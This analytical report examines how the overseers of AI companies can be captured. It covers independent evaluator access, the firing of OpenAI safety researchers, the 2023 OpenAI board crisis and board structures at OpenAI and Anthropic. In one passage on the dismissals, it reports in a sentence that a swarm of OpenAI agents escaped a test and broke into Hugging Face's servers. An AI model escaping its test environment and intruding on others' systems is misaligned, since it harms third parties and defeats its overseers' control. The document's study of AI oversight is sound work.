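The best evidence on financial dependence comes from a field experiment in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. The state's most polluting plants have had to submit yearly environmental audits since 1996. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. On paper, the safeguards were strict. No audit firm could serve the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could withdraw the licence of any firm that filed false reports.

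Nobody involved trusted the audit results. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while an honest audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were presumably making up their readings. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a new system. They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to it for two years.

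| | Usual system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid the auditor | The plant | A central fund |
| Fee | About 24,000 rupees on average | A flat 45,000 rupees in the first year; 35,000 to 52,500 in the second, depending on accuracy |
| Who checked the readings | Hardly anyone | Engineers from independent colleges, who repeated a random 20% of them without warning |

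To see how honestly auditors reported under the usual system, the researchers sent the same engineers to some of the plants that had stayed in it. About 29% of audit reports there falsely put a reading below the legal limit, and a suspicious number of readings fell just under it. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to make this kind of false report. Several audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully in the new one, so the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

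The plants' emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly because the dirtiest plants cleaned up. Accurate reports put those plants at the greatest risk, since the regulator kept its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

The experiment made all its changes at once, so it can't show which one helped most. Duflo and colleagues think the changes depended on each other. If nobody had checked the readings, a plant could have undone the effect of higher fees with a side payment. Checks alone would have done little if auditors still needed a reputation for leniency to win work. Some evidence, though not from the random assignment itself, suggests that paying auditors for accuracy helped further in the second year.

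The Gujarat findings are encouraging for AI oversight because honest reporting depended heavily on who hired the auditor, which a rule can change. But the auditors' task was simpler than an AI evaluator's. An engineer could return to the same chimney a week or two later and measure the same gas. A second evaluator can repeat a test on an AI model, but matching results establish only that both ran the test properly, not that the test measures danger. The regulator in Gujarat could also fine or close a plant, so a truthful report had consequences. If a board can ignore its evaluators, better reports may change very little.

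### Shared status and outlook

Overseers can come to favour an industry without wanting anything from it. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, proposed this as part of the reason US bank regulators spent two decades giving banks much of what they asked for. The regulators may have sincerely believed that lighter rules were good for the public. Kwak explained this belief through what he called cultural capture, in which people are more likely to accept an argument from someone they see as one of their own group, who has higher status, or whom they know socially, even when the argument is no better.

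Kwak supports this with experiments from outside regulation. Swiss officers in training trusted members of their own platoon more than members of other platoons, even though the army had assigned them to platoons at random. In another experiment, people offered more money to players labeled "stars", supposedly for doing well in a trivia quiz, although the labels were close to random. These experiments establish that people behave this way in general, but not that this behavior changed any particular banking rule.

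Kwak's most vivid evidence is an anecdote from 2010, when staff setting up a new consumer protection bureau visited a large financial institution. An executive introduced himself to someone he took for one of the visitors. "No, I'm one of you," replied the person, who turned out to work for the bank's main regulator. Kwak thinks the slip happened because regulators usually station a team inside a large bank.

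Kwak admits that cultural capture will usually be impossible to prove. Regulators always have respectable reasons for what they decide, and nobody can observe how much of a belief came from evidence and how much from the people they spend time with. In *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016), he noted that it would be hard to find data on, for example, which regulators' children go to school with lobbyists' children. He also says that this influence is capture in the strict sense only if the industry cultivates social ties on purpose to move regulators away from the public interest. People who share an office for a year may grow fond of each other without any such plan.

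Status came up in seven of Wei and colleagues' interviews. One expert described politicians who wanted to be close to "the cool tech CEO", and another described executives who dismissed critics as people who had never built anything. But no interviewee suggested that regulators identified with the AI industry in the way Kwak's bank regulators identified with banks. Kwak contrasts bank regulators with the staff of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), many of whom took the job because they wanted to protect the environment. People who become AI evaluators because they fear losing control of AI may be more like the EPA staff, and so might resist identifying with the industry. But many of a company's own safety researchers have the same fears, and an evaluator may find it hard to doubt someone who seems to share their concerns.

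### Who lets AI evaluators in

Evaluators in AI have reduced their dependence on AI companies for money. METR relies mainly on donations. It has accepted no funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones. The UK AI Security Institute is among its funders, and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. But companies give METR large amounts of free tokens, the units of text by which they normally charge customers for using a model. METR could perhaps raise the money to replace these, though it couldn't buy access to a model that a company had not released.

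Access therefore gives companies more influence over METR than money does. For METR's first Frontier Risk Report, which examined the danger of AI agents deliberately causing harm inside AI companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models and review unpublished evidence. METR wrote each company a private report. The company had no editorial control over the public report, but it could then decide which unpublished evidence METR could disclose. Such an arrangement lets a company withhold the evidence readers would need to judge a conclusion it dislikes.

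METR's policy, described in *How we protect confidential information* (2026), tells staff not to comment on AI companies on the basis of non-public information, and to avoid sweeping statements about a company's abilities except in official communications. Companies would be unlikely to give METR access without such rules. But if a company exaggerates its safety in public, the outsiders who know the most may be unable to contradict it until METR publishes something official. In an earlier post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said it hadn't meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight.

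The access has since become much deeper. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as the company does. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment, and Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

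This should make it much harder to mislead an evaluator by choosing what to show. Someone with access to internal tools could find the four test runs that nobody mentioned. It also puts the evaluators in roughly the position of Kwak's resident bank regulators. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Six people working at Anthropic's desks do depend on it in a practical sense, but it's hard to see how else they could examine internal systems.

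OpenAI followed in November, reaching agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, sets out protocols for disputes, conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication. Transluce will spend six weeks at OpenAI reviewing how well the company's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes what Transluce expected to publish and the conditions its staff would work under. This is a useful precaution, because outsiders will know to ask why if the eventual report contains much less.

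Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but OpenAI's pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord, in which companies promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), praised the choice of partners and welcomed the pilot as voluntary, but said it didn't meet Altman's pledge of 12 September. Because OpenAI was free to offer no access, it could also offer less than Altman had promised.

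The reform in Gujarat took away the plant's control over both the choice of auditor and the fee. METR is funded by donors rather than by fees from AI companies, but the companies still choose their evaluators. A company that disliked a report could decline to renew the evaluator's access, or renew it for a shorter visit with a narrower scope. An evaluator that knows this may soften its language a little to keep access it considers valuable for safety. It might be right to do so, since a blunt report that ends all access could leave the public knowing less in the long run.

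Government institutes have a public budget, which reduces companies' financial influence over them but doesn't eliminate it. An expert told Wei and colleagues that some government posts have no public funding or need outside money, and that companies can help fill the gap. Even a publicly funded institute needs the developer's consent to inspect an unreleased system, as METR does, unless the law gives it a right to do so. The developer can ask for a say over publication in return.

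### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside evaluators also learn much from a company's staff, who know which questions to ask and where the awkward results are. In October 2026 a dispute at OpenAI raised the question of how freely those staff may talk, after the company fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), an Associated Press report, sets out both sides.

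OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", and that it could not do its work without a high degree of trust. It gave no further details of what the three had done.

The researchers accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR, and that he got no further explanation. He said that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate an incident in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep advanced AI systems open to monitoring. According to a letter the three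 posted to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

These accounts conflict about motive, but much of the rest could be true on both sides, because an employee can share something in good faith, as part of the job, and still break a rule about how to share it. To judge between them, an outsider would need to see the material and the policy, and would want to know whether OpenAI treats similar breaches the same way when they don't involve safety. None of that is public. OpenAI has legitimate secrets, and METR's own rules show that evaluators take confidentiality seriously. But a company could also use a confidentiality rule to control what its evaluators learn.

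The dismissals may affect oversight whichever side is right. The researchers feared that OpenAI's statements about them, inside and outside the company, had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety. An employee who doesn't know exactly what the three did wrong can't be sure of avoiding the same mistake, so the safest course is to tell evaluators as little as possible. OpenAI's protocols for its November pilot cover discussions between assessors and employees. Written rules could reduce the problem if they set out in advance what staff may share and staff believe that following them will protect their jobs.

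## The OpenAI board crisis of November 2023

OpenAI's board acted firmly when it dismissed Sam Altman, but it depended on the staff and on Microsoft, the company's largest investor, more than its directors had realised. Within five days, they agreed to reinstate him.

### Who held power at OpenAI in 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. By 2019 its leaders needed far more money for research, so they set up a for-profit subsidiary that could take investment but capped what investors could earn. The nonprofit's board controlled both. Confino (2023), in *OpenAI’s ‘unusual’ board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission*, explained that the board had no duty to earn shareholders a return and that investors had no seats on it. The cap on returns was loose, and Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, wrote in 2019 that it was "larger than 90% of public companies", according to court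 documents reported by GeekWire, a technology news site.

Microsoft had committed $13 billion to OpenAI by 2023 but had no vote on the board. Under the 2019 agreement, a change of structure, a merger or a dissolution needed approval from investors, whose votes were weighted by how much they had contributed. Microsoft had contributed 85% of the total, so it could veto any of these. It could not veto the choice of chief executive.

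After several directors left in quick succession, the board had six members. Three worked for the company: Altman; Greg Brockman, its president, who also chaired the board; and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The other three came from outside: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at a Georgetown University policy centre.

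The board could not agree on new members. In testimony published in Heath (2026), *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, Toner said that Altman had stalled on adding an expert on AI safety and had usually proposed people with commercial startup backgrounds. One expert the board considered, Paul Christiano, joined almost three years later.

The board had six members, so dismissing Altman required four votes. Altman and Brockman were unlikely to vote for it, so all four of the others had to agree. According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, but it had not seemed feasible until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam".

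### The five days

On Thursday 16 November the four directors signed a document dismissing Altman. That night they told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that she would be interim chief executive. They told Altman at noon on Friday and announced the dismissal at once. The board said that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the directors, which had hindered their ability to do their job (OpenAI, 2023). It gave no examples. The board also removed Brockman as a director but expected him to stay on as president. He quit within hours, as did the head of research, Jakub Pachocki, and a few others. Murati had told Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, 10 to 15 minutes before Altman found out.

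On Saturday morning Nadella texted Altman that he had an idea. By that evening Microsoft's lawyers had prepared the papers for a new subsidiary that could employ Altman and his colleagues, and they were ready to file them on Monday. The same weekend, the directors spoke to Anthropic's leaders about a merger in which Anthropic would take over the leadership of OpenAI. Those talks ended quickly because of what Sutskever called practical obstacles. He didn't know what they were, but Microsoft's veto over mergers may have been one.

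On Sunday the directors negotiated over Altman's return. They then replaced Murati, who wanted him back, with another interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. The board said in a statement that day that it stood by its decision to remove Altman. That night Nadella announced that Microsoft was ready to hire Altman and key members of his team.

By Monday, employees were signing a letter to the board saying they would leave for the Microsoft subsidiary unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman and Brockman. Field (2026) reports in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* that the first signature was Murati's. Sutskever also signed, and said he regretted his part in the dismissal. That night, Confino counted more than 700 signatures out of roughly 750 employees. The total later passed 750, so the workforce must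 have been slightly larger than Confino thought, but nearly everyone had signed.

After Sutskever changed his mind, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner could still outvote him three to one, because Altman and Brockman were off the board. But they gave way on Tuesday. Altman returned as chief executive, though without immediately regaining his board seat. McCauley, Toner and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, joined by Bret Taylor, a technology executive, as chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. In a message to staff published by OpenAI, Altman said the company had not lost a single employee.

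### Why the board's legal power was not enough

The board could dismiss the chief executive, but it could not make anyone work for his replacement. Most of OpenAI's value came from the skill of its staff and the use of Microsoft's computers, neither of which the board owned.

A threat to quit is more believable when the person making it would lose little money by leaving. OpenAI employees would normally have lost a lot, because many held stakes in the company and were about to sell some of them. SemiAnalysis' *Microsoft Swallows OpenAI's Core Team*, written during the crisis, put the stakes of key employees at more than $10 million each. A group of investors led by Thrive Capital had offered to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The sale was due to close in early December, but the money had not arrived, and Fortune (2023) judged the deal as good as dead unless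 Altman came back. Employees therefore stood to lose money even if they stayed under a new chief executive.

Microsoft's offer then meant that employees would lose less money by leaving. Microsoft estimated that it would cost about $25 billion to hire OpenAI's staff and match their pay and the shares they had been promised. That averages about $33 million each for 750 people, although the actual amounts would surely have been very unequal.

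The letter also let employees see, before anyone had to resign, how many others would go. A researcher who resigned alone could be replaced, and would have given up a job for nothing. Each new signature made signing safer, until the greater risk may have been staying at a nearly empty company. *Corporate Governance Lessons from the OpenAI Controversy*, a CLS Blue Sky Blog post by governance specialists, compared the staff's action to "informal unionization".

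Whether directors should give in to such a threat depends on how likely they think the staff are to leave and how bad that would be for the mission. Suppose they score the outcome at 100 if OpenAI keeps its staff under a new chief executive, 60 if Altman returns with a new board, and 10 if nearly everyone leaves. If the chance of a mass departure is p, holding out has an average score of 100 − 90p, which is above 60 only if p is below 44%. Directors who score Altman's return at 30 should hold out unless p is above 78%. A director who thinks an empty company is no worse than Altman's return should hold out whatever the value of p.

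Toner may have been close to that last position. According to Sutskever, when executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman and that this would be inconsistent with its mission, Toner replied that it would be consistent. Murati texted Altman that the directors "don't care if everyone quits". Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which Toner would be right, but thought she was definitely wrong in this case. He said he withdrew his support for the dismissal because he believed OpenAI would be destroyed.

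If the staff had left, they would have gone on to build AI for Microsoft, under directors who answer to shareholders. A board that cared about its mission had reason to avoid that, so the threat to leave probably worked better on conscientious directors than it would have on indifferent ones.

Microsoft never had to spend the $25 billion, because the board gave in. Nadella testified that hiring everyone was "definitely not my preferred thing", but that losing them to a competitor would have been worse. Microsoft therefore had its own reasons to go through with the offer, which made it easy to believe.

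Confino also pointed out that Microsoft could withhold the computing power OpenAI ran on. Nadella doesn't seem to have threatened this openly, since he said publicly that he planned to stay in business with OpenAI, but the directors would have known it was possible. OpenAI may also have depended on Microsoft for cash. Musk alleges in his complaint, reproduced in HackerNoon's *Microsoft’s Shadow Looms Over OpenAI*, that Microsoft had paid only a fraction of its $13 billion by then. OpenAI has since spread its computing across several suppliers, which weakens this kind of pressure. A threat by staff to leave would also matter less in a company whose AI systems did most of the research.

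The directors needed an alternative of their own. A merger with Anthropic might have provided one, because Anthropic had experienced leaders and researchers. A chief executive whom the staff would follow might have been enough. Murati was the obvious choice, and much of the evidence against Altman had come from her. But Toner said Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind", and testified that Murati showed no interest in telling her team where the evidence had come from.

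Secrecy made all this harder. Sutskever kept his memo of complaints from Altman because he thought Altman would "find a way to make them disappear". The fear was reasonable, because Altman and Brockman had suggested in April that D'Angelo should leave the board. But directors who tell nobody their plans can't find out how the staff will react, or win any of them over. Sutskever had not expected employees to feel strongly either way.

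### Who chose the new directors

Altman consulted Microsoft as he negotiated the new board's membership, though the company had no formal role in choosing it. GeekWire's *‘Strong, strong no’* describes texts from 21 November in which Altman asked Microsoft's executives about possible directors. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, gave the "strong, strong no" to Diane Greene, who had run Google's cloud business. Nadella objected to her and to Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director. He later confirmed that he did so because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. He suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, who joined the board the following March.

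Summers got a board seat even though Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had called him "mercurial" and too risky. Nadella testified that Altman had started the discussions and that the board could have ignored Nadella's suggestions. Legally it could, but with nearly all the staff ready to move to Microsoft, the directors would have struggled to insist on someone Microsoft strongly opposed.

Musk's lawyer asked why none of Nadella's suggestions came from a safety background. Nadella replied that he did not think safety was the problem. He wanted a board mature enough to make sure OpenAI "doesn't blow up". That is a sensible aim for a company with $13 billion at stake, but it is narrower than the nonprofit's, because humanity could in some circumstances be better off if OpenAI slowed down or stopped.

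Microsoft also got a non-voting observer seat on the board, but had given it up by July 2024, when Meyer (2024) welcomed the change in *It's for the best that Microsoft and Apple won't be observing*. The CMA, the UK's competition authority, had opened an inquiry in December 2023 because Microsoft might have played an important part in Altman's return. The CMA believed that Microsoft had been able to materially influence OpenAI's policy since 2019, which Microsoft acknowledged, and examined whether that influence had grown into control. It eventually found "a high level of material influence" over commercial policy, but not full control, according to the BBC's *UK competition watchdog drops Microsoft-OpenAI probe*. The CMA was applying merger law, under which a company can have a great deal of influence without triggering a review.

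### What the directors knew

Most of the detail about the dismissal comes from a lawsuit. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left in 2018, sued in 2024, accusing its leaders of abandoning the nonprofit mission. In May 2026 a jury decided against him because he had sued too late, and did not rule on the merits, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). The verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported. The outcome therefore does not show whether the board was right in 2023. The testimony is still valuable because witnesses gave it under oath and faced questions from both sides, although Musk's lawyers selected many of the documents to support his case.

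Toner said that the directors acted on "a pattern of behavior", with no single cause. It concerned Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. McCauley agreed under questioning that six incidents had contributed. Three were about OpenAI's internal safety board, which reviewed models before release:

- Altman had told the directors that the safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4.
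- He had not disclosed that OpenAI had tested GPT-4 in India before that review.
- He had said that the legal department did not think GPT-4 Turbo needed one.

McCauley considered the first and third of these statements misleading. The other incidents were the delay in adding a safety expert, the release of ChatGPT without notice to the board, and Altman's claim that McCauley thought Toner should obviously leave. Toner learned of ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter. Altman said the board had been discussing a chat product for months, but acknowledged that he had probably not emailed it about that release. In the Associated Press article *OpenAI chief Sam Altman makes a high-stakes appearance in his court bout* (2026), he rejects the charge of dishonesty and calls himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson".

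The strength of this evidence varies. McCauley knew first-hand what she had said about Toner, and Toner knew first-hand that nobody had told her about ChatGPT. The complaint about GPT-4 Turbo rested on screenshots from Murati. Sutskever put them in the 52-page memo he wrote for the three outside directors, but he never asked Jason Kwon, the executive whose advice Altman had allegedly misreported. He also did not know whether the model had gone through the safety review. In the memo he suggested other people for the board to interview, but he was not aware of anyone having interviewed them. He testified that the process was rushed because the directors were inexperienced, and that second-hand knowledge should be "an invitation for further investigation".

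The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. In a summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust. It found that the old board had acted within its discretion and that its public statement had accurately described its reasons. But it also found that the board had acted quickly, without a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond, and that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

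WilmerHale also found that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Half of the six incidents in McCauley's testimony involved safety reviews, but both accounts could be right, because directors can object to false statements about a safety review without thinking the product is dangerous. Murati, who supplied much of the evidence, said her own concerns were entirely about management. But if the chief executive misreports safety reviews, the board can't tell which products are dangerous, so the distinction between concerns about honesty and concerns about safety matters less for an oversight body than for an ordinary company board.

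It is unclear from the summary which of the allegations against Altman were true. OpenAI did not publish the report itself (OODA Loop, *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors*, 2024). Shivon Zilis, a former director who testified for Musk, criticised the investigators for not telling the public what had really happened (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, 2026).

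People also disagree about how independent the review was. Taylor and Summers oversaw it, and Altman had proposed both of them for the board. McCauley had doubted that Taylor could be impartial, partly because she recalled him saying he had known Altman for a long time. Sutskever had no reason to doubt either man's independence. The findings confirm that the old board gave its real reasons and had the right to act on them, so they don't read like a simple exoneration.

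### Capture, correction or a fight between factions

If investors and staff captured the board, both their intent and the effect are unusually clear. The letter demanded that the directors resign and reinstate Altman. Most of them resigned, and Altman returned. The staff had shares to sell, and Nadella testified that Microsoft had taken on a "massive dependency" on OpenAI.

It is much less clear that the board moved away from its mandate. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI at the time, testified that the new directors lacked the safety experience of those they replaced. In 2024 the company broke up her team and another that worked on keeping AI under human control, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). These are reasons for suspicion, but the company broke up the teams months after the board changed and may have had other reasons, and the old board had also failed to add a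 safety expert.

The directors may well have served their mission by giving in, since the alternative was to lose everyone to Microsoft. They could still have been captured, because a threat can work by making surrender the best choice left. The fair comparison is with what they would have done without the threat, which was presumably to keep Altman out. So a great deal depends on whether dismissing him was good for the mission in the first place.

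People who think Altman's firing was a mistake can see the revolt as a justified check on the board. The directors had relied on second-hand evidence and would not explain their decision. Nadella testified that he never got a specific reason for it, and Murati said people could not trust the process. Employees are free to leave a company if they have lost confidence in its board, and Microsoft was free to hire them.

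But the staff were in a poor position to judge. They had not heard the case against Altman, and McCauley testified about reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been an "evil coup". Staff who wanted an explanation could have demanded one, or an independent inquiry, before any director lost a seat. Their letter demanded resignations instead, and the inquiry came only after the board had changed. A post by governance specialists on the CLS Blue Sky Blog argues that boards should be willing to reverse a decision based on bad information, but that a board that reverses mainly because of outside pressure will almost always lose credibility.

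WilmerHale's finding that Altman's conduct did not mandate removal is weaker support for the revolt than it sounds, because a board may dismiss a chief executive it no longer trusts even if it isn't obliged to. David Schizer, a nonprofit expert whom Musk's lawyers paid to testify, assumed that Musk's side could prove its facts, and said that choosing and evaluating the chief executive is one of a nonprofit board's most important responsibilities.

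There is also good evidence of a fight between factions. Both sides had tried to change who sat on the board well before November. In October 2023 Toner published an article that Sutskever recalled as praising Anthropic and criticising OpenAI. Sutskever discussed with Altman whether she should leave the board, and he supported the idea at least at one point, weeks before he voted with her. Toner thought that Altman and Brockman had wanted D'Angelo out because he was overseeing the company more actively.

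If the four directors had dismissed Altman to advance an ideology or a rival company, the dismissal would have been an act of capture. The talks with Anthropic are the main reason to suspect this. Sutskever recalled that the other directors were much more supportive of a merger than he was, Toner most of all. In a post quoted by the Marketing AI Institute, Toner said that she had not arranged the call and that Sutskever was wrong about the other directors' support. OpenAI's lawyer also pointed to Toner's past association with Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation linked to Holden Karnofsky, who is married to one of Anthropic's leaders. That connection is distant, and WilmerHale found that the board's public reasons were its real ones, which counts against a hidden purpose.

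These explanations can overlap. A faction might use investors' money to win, and a board that made a bad decision can still be captured by the people who punish it. On the evidence so far, staff and investors deliberately pressed the board into reversing its decision, but nobody has shown that this made the board depart from its mandate.

| Question | What the answer would suggest |
|---|---|
| Did employees with few shares sign as readily as those with many? | If they did, money explains less of the revolt. If they signed mainly because others had, the near-unanimous total says little about what they believed. |
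| Did Altman mislead the directors about safety reviews? | If he did, the revolt reversed a decision that served the mandate, which points to capture. If he did not, it looks more like a justified check. |
| Did any director discuss a merger with Anthropic before the dismissal? | Earlier talks would point to a faction with its own plan. Talks that began afterwards fit a board looking for replacement staff. |
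| Would Microsoft have cut off computing power or money if the board had held out? | A private warning would make Microsoft's part in the pressure much larger than the offer of jobs suggests. |
| Did the new board accept risks that the old one would have refused? | A consistent change would be the best evidence that the board moved away from its mandate. |

Employees' share records and dated signatures could answer part of the first question. WilmerHale's lawyers probably looked into the second, and OpenAI could publish their full report.

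## Who can appoint, remove and override the overseers

Three of the four OpenAI directors who voted to dismiss Altman lost their seats within a week, and the dismissal lasted only a few days. The board that replaced them chose the firm that investigated the dismissal, brought Altman back as a director and approved the 2025 restructuring.

Filling seats has several advantages over buying votes. In Dal Bó's model, the captor needs a new offer for every decision, whereas an appointment covers every decision a member makes until the term ends. The captor also doesn't have to change anyone's mind, because it can appoint people who already hold convenient views. These members take no bribes and vote as they think best, so an investigator would find nothing wrong in their conduct. The power to remove members can influence them even if no one uses it, because members who want to stay will consider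 what would get them dismissed.

When overseers elect their successors, a captor who controls a majority can also gain the remaining seats. Suppose five trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors by majority vote. A captor who has won over three of them can control all five seats within a year, because those three can decide who fills each seat that opens.

When one body chooses another, a captor needs even fewer people. If five trustees elect four of a company's seven directors by majority vote, a captor who controls three trustees can choose a majority of the board.

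### Ben & Jerry's

Ben & Jerry's, an ice-cream maker known for its progressive politics, was the only company before OpenAI and Anthropic to let self-appointed people overrule its investors for the sake of a social mission, according to Fried and Reiter (2026) in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*. When the consumer-goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to a separate Ben & Jerry's board controlled by independent directors who would choose their own successors. These directors were mission guardians, with the power to overrule Unilever to protect the "social mission" and "brand integrity" of Ben & Jerry's. Unilever kept control of operations and finance.

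For about two decades the board and Unilever settled their disputes in private. In July 2021 the board, chaired by Anuradha Mittal, decided that Ben & Jerry's should not renew the licence of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel, and announced the decision over Unilever's objections. Opponents of the decision boycotted both companies, several American states sold their Unilever securities, and an activist investor intervened. Unilever's chief executive resigned during the dispute, and Unilever lost more in market value than Ben & Jerry's was worth, though a company of that size can lose value for many reasons.

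The directors had a strong position on paper, because the Israeli company needed the consent of Ben & Jerry's to renew its licence. In 2022, before the licence ran out, Unilever gave the Israeli company everything it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently, so the company no longer needed a renewal. The directors and Unilever fought three legal cases, one of which was still open in May 2026. In 2025 Unilever spun off its ice-cream businesses into another company.

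Unilever got its way in 2022 without removing a director or changing a vote. The agreement protected the directors' seats, but Unilever controlled commercial contracts, and a licence is both a commercial contract and a question of brand integrity. The directors could only go to court afterwards. A similar dispute could arise at an AI company whose safety committee controls releases while its managers control commercial agreements. If the managers want to give a cloud provider a copy of a new model, each side could plausibly claim the decision.

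### OpenAI since October 2025

The OpenAI Foundation can replace the company's directors, but nine of the Foundation's roughly 11 directors also sit on the company's board, assuming nobody has left since the latest appointments. If the Foundation considered replacing that board, those nine would be voting on their own dismissal.

The Safety and Security Committee has the same problem. It can hold back a model until the company takes the precautions the committee asks for, but the Foundation's board chooses its members. Kolter and Christiano are the only Foundation directors who aren't also on the company's board, so at least three of the committee's roughly five members are also company directors.

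One advantage of the overlap is that directors who attend the company's board meetings hear about problems that a separate board might not learn of for months. Toner, for example, learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. But these directors also help set the company's commercial plans, which makes it hard for them to judge independently whether safety should delay a plan they have just approved.

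A board can normally change its committees or take back the powers it gave them. A memorandum of understanding that OpenAI signed with California's attorney general in October 2025 makes this harder. One of its terms lets Kolter see the information the company's directors receive about safety decisions. The directors can repeal an internal rule by vote, but they cannot release themselves from a promise to a state official who can take them to court. This gives an elected official outside OpenAI some say over changes to the overseers' powers.

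The memorandum is an imperfect safeguard because the attorney general has to find out about a breach and think it worth a lawsuit. California's decision to sue OpenAI over another matter in November 2026 does make the threat of a lawsuit credible. More importantly, the attorney general does not pick the committee's members, so the Foundation's board could keep every promise it made and still fill the committee with people who never object.

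Christiano's appointment in September 2026 was a step in the other direction, because it gave the Foundation a second director, alongside Kolter, who is not on the company's board. OpenAI had promised Delaware's attorney general that there would be at least two such directors within a year of the restructuring, one of them the safety committee's chair. But Christiano has only one vote in about 11 on the Foundation's board and one in about five on the committee.

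Christiano became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, a government office now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in 2024. It is unclear whether he still held a government post when he joined the Foundation's board. If he did, he would have duties both to an office that tests models from OpenAI and its rivals and to the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. The rivals would have good reason to object even if he took no part in testing their models.

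Critics disagree about whether OpenAI's overseers have too little power or too much. Not For Private Gain campaigned for stronger nonprofit control. Fried and Reiter think OpenAI tried to limit its overseers' power in 2025 but could not go far, because it began as a nonprofit supervised by Delaware and California. They think investors still face the risk that the overseers will act destructively, as they believe the board did in 2023.

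### Anthropic's share classes

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses most of the company's directors, and its trustees do not sit on the board. The Trust has had this role since before the company went public in November 2026. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic sold shares at $83 each and expected to keep about $117 billion after costs, including the proceeds of a private sale.

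Anthropic now has five classes of shares. The table draws on the prospectus cover in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) and on Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026). "General votes" are votes on matters that stockholders ordinarily decide.

| Class | Who holds it | What its holders vote on | Financial stake |
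|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and others, including the founders | General votes, with at most 49.9% of the total between them | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | General votes, with 50.1% of the total | None |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing most of the directors | None |
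| E | Employees other than the founders | A few limited matters | None |

The trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors. Class F and Class A stockholders elect the other three, so in practice the founders choose them. Two are Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president, who chairs the board. The third had not been named when Reuters reported on the draft prospectus (*Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, 2026, reprinted by Ya Libnan).

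Four of Anthropic's seven founders can decide how to vote the Class F share. If they cannot form a majority, the share's votes follow the split among the public's Class A votes. New shares don't dilute it. It expires once the founders' company has had fewer than three of the seven as members for 90 days. Founders can lose their place by leaving Anthropic or selling too much stock, but according to Lichtenberg they could give away 98% of their shares and still keep a say.

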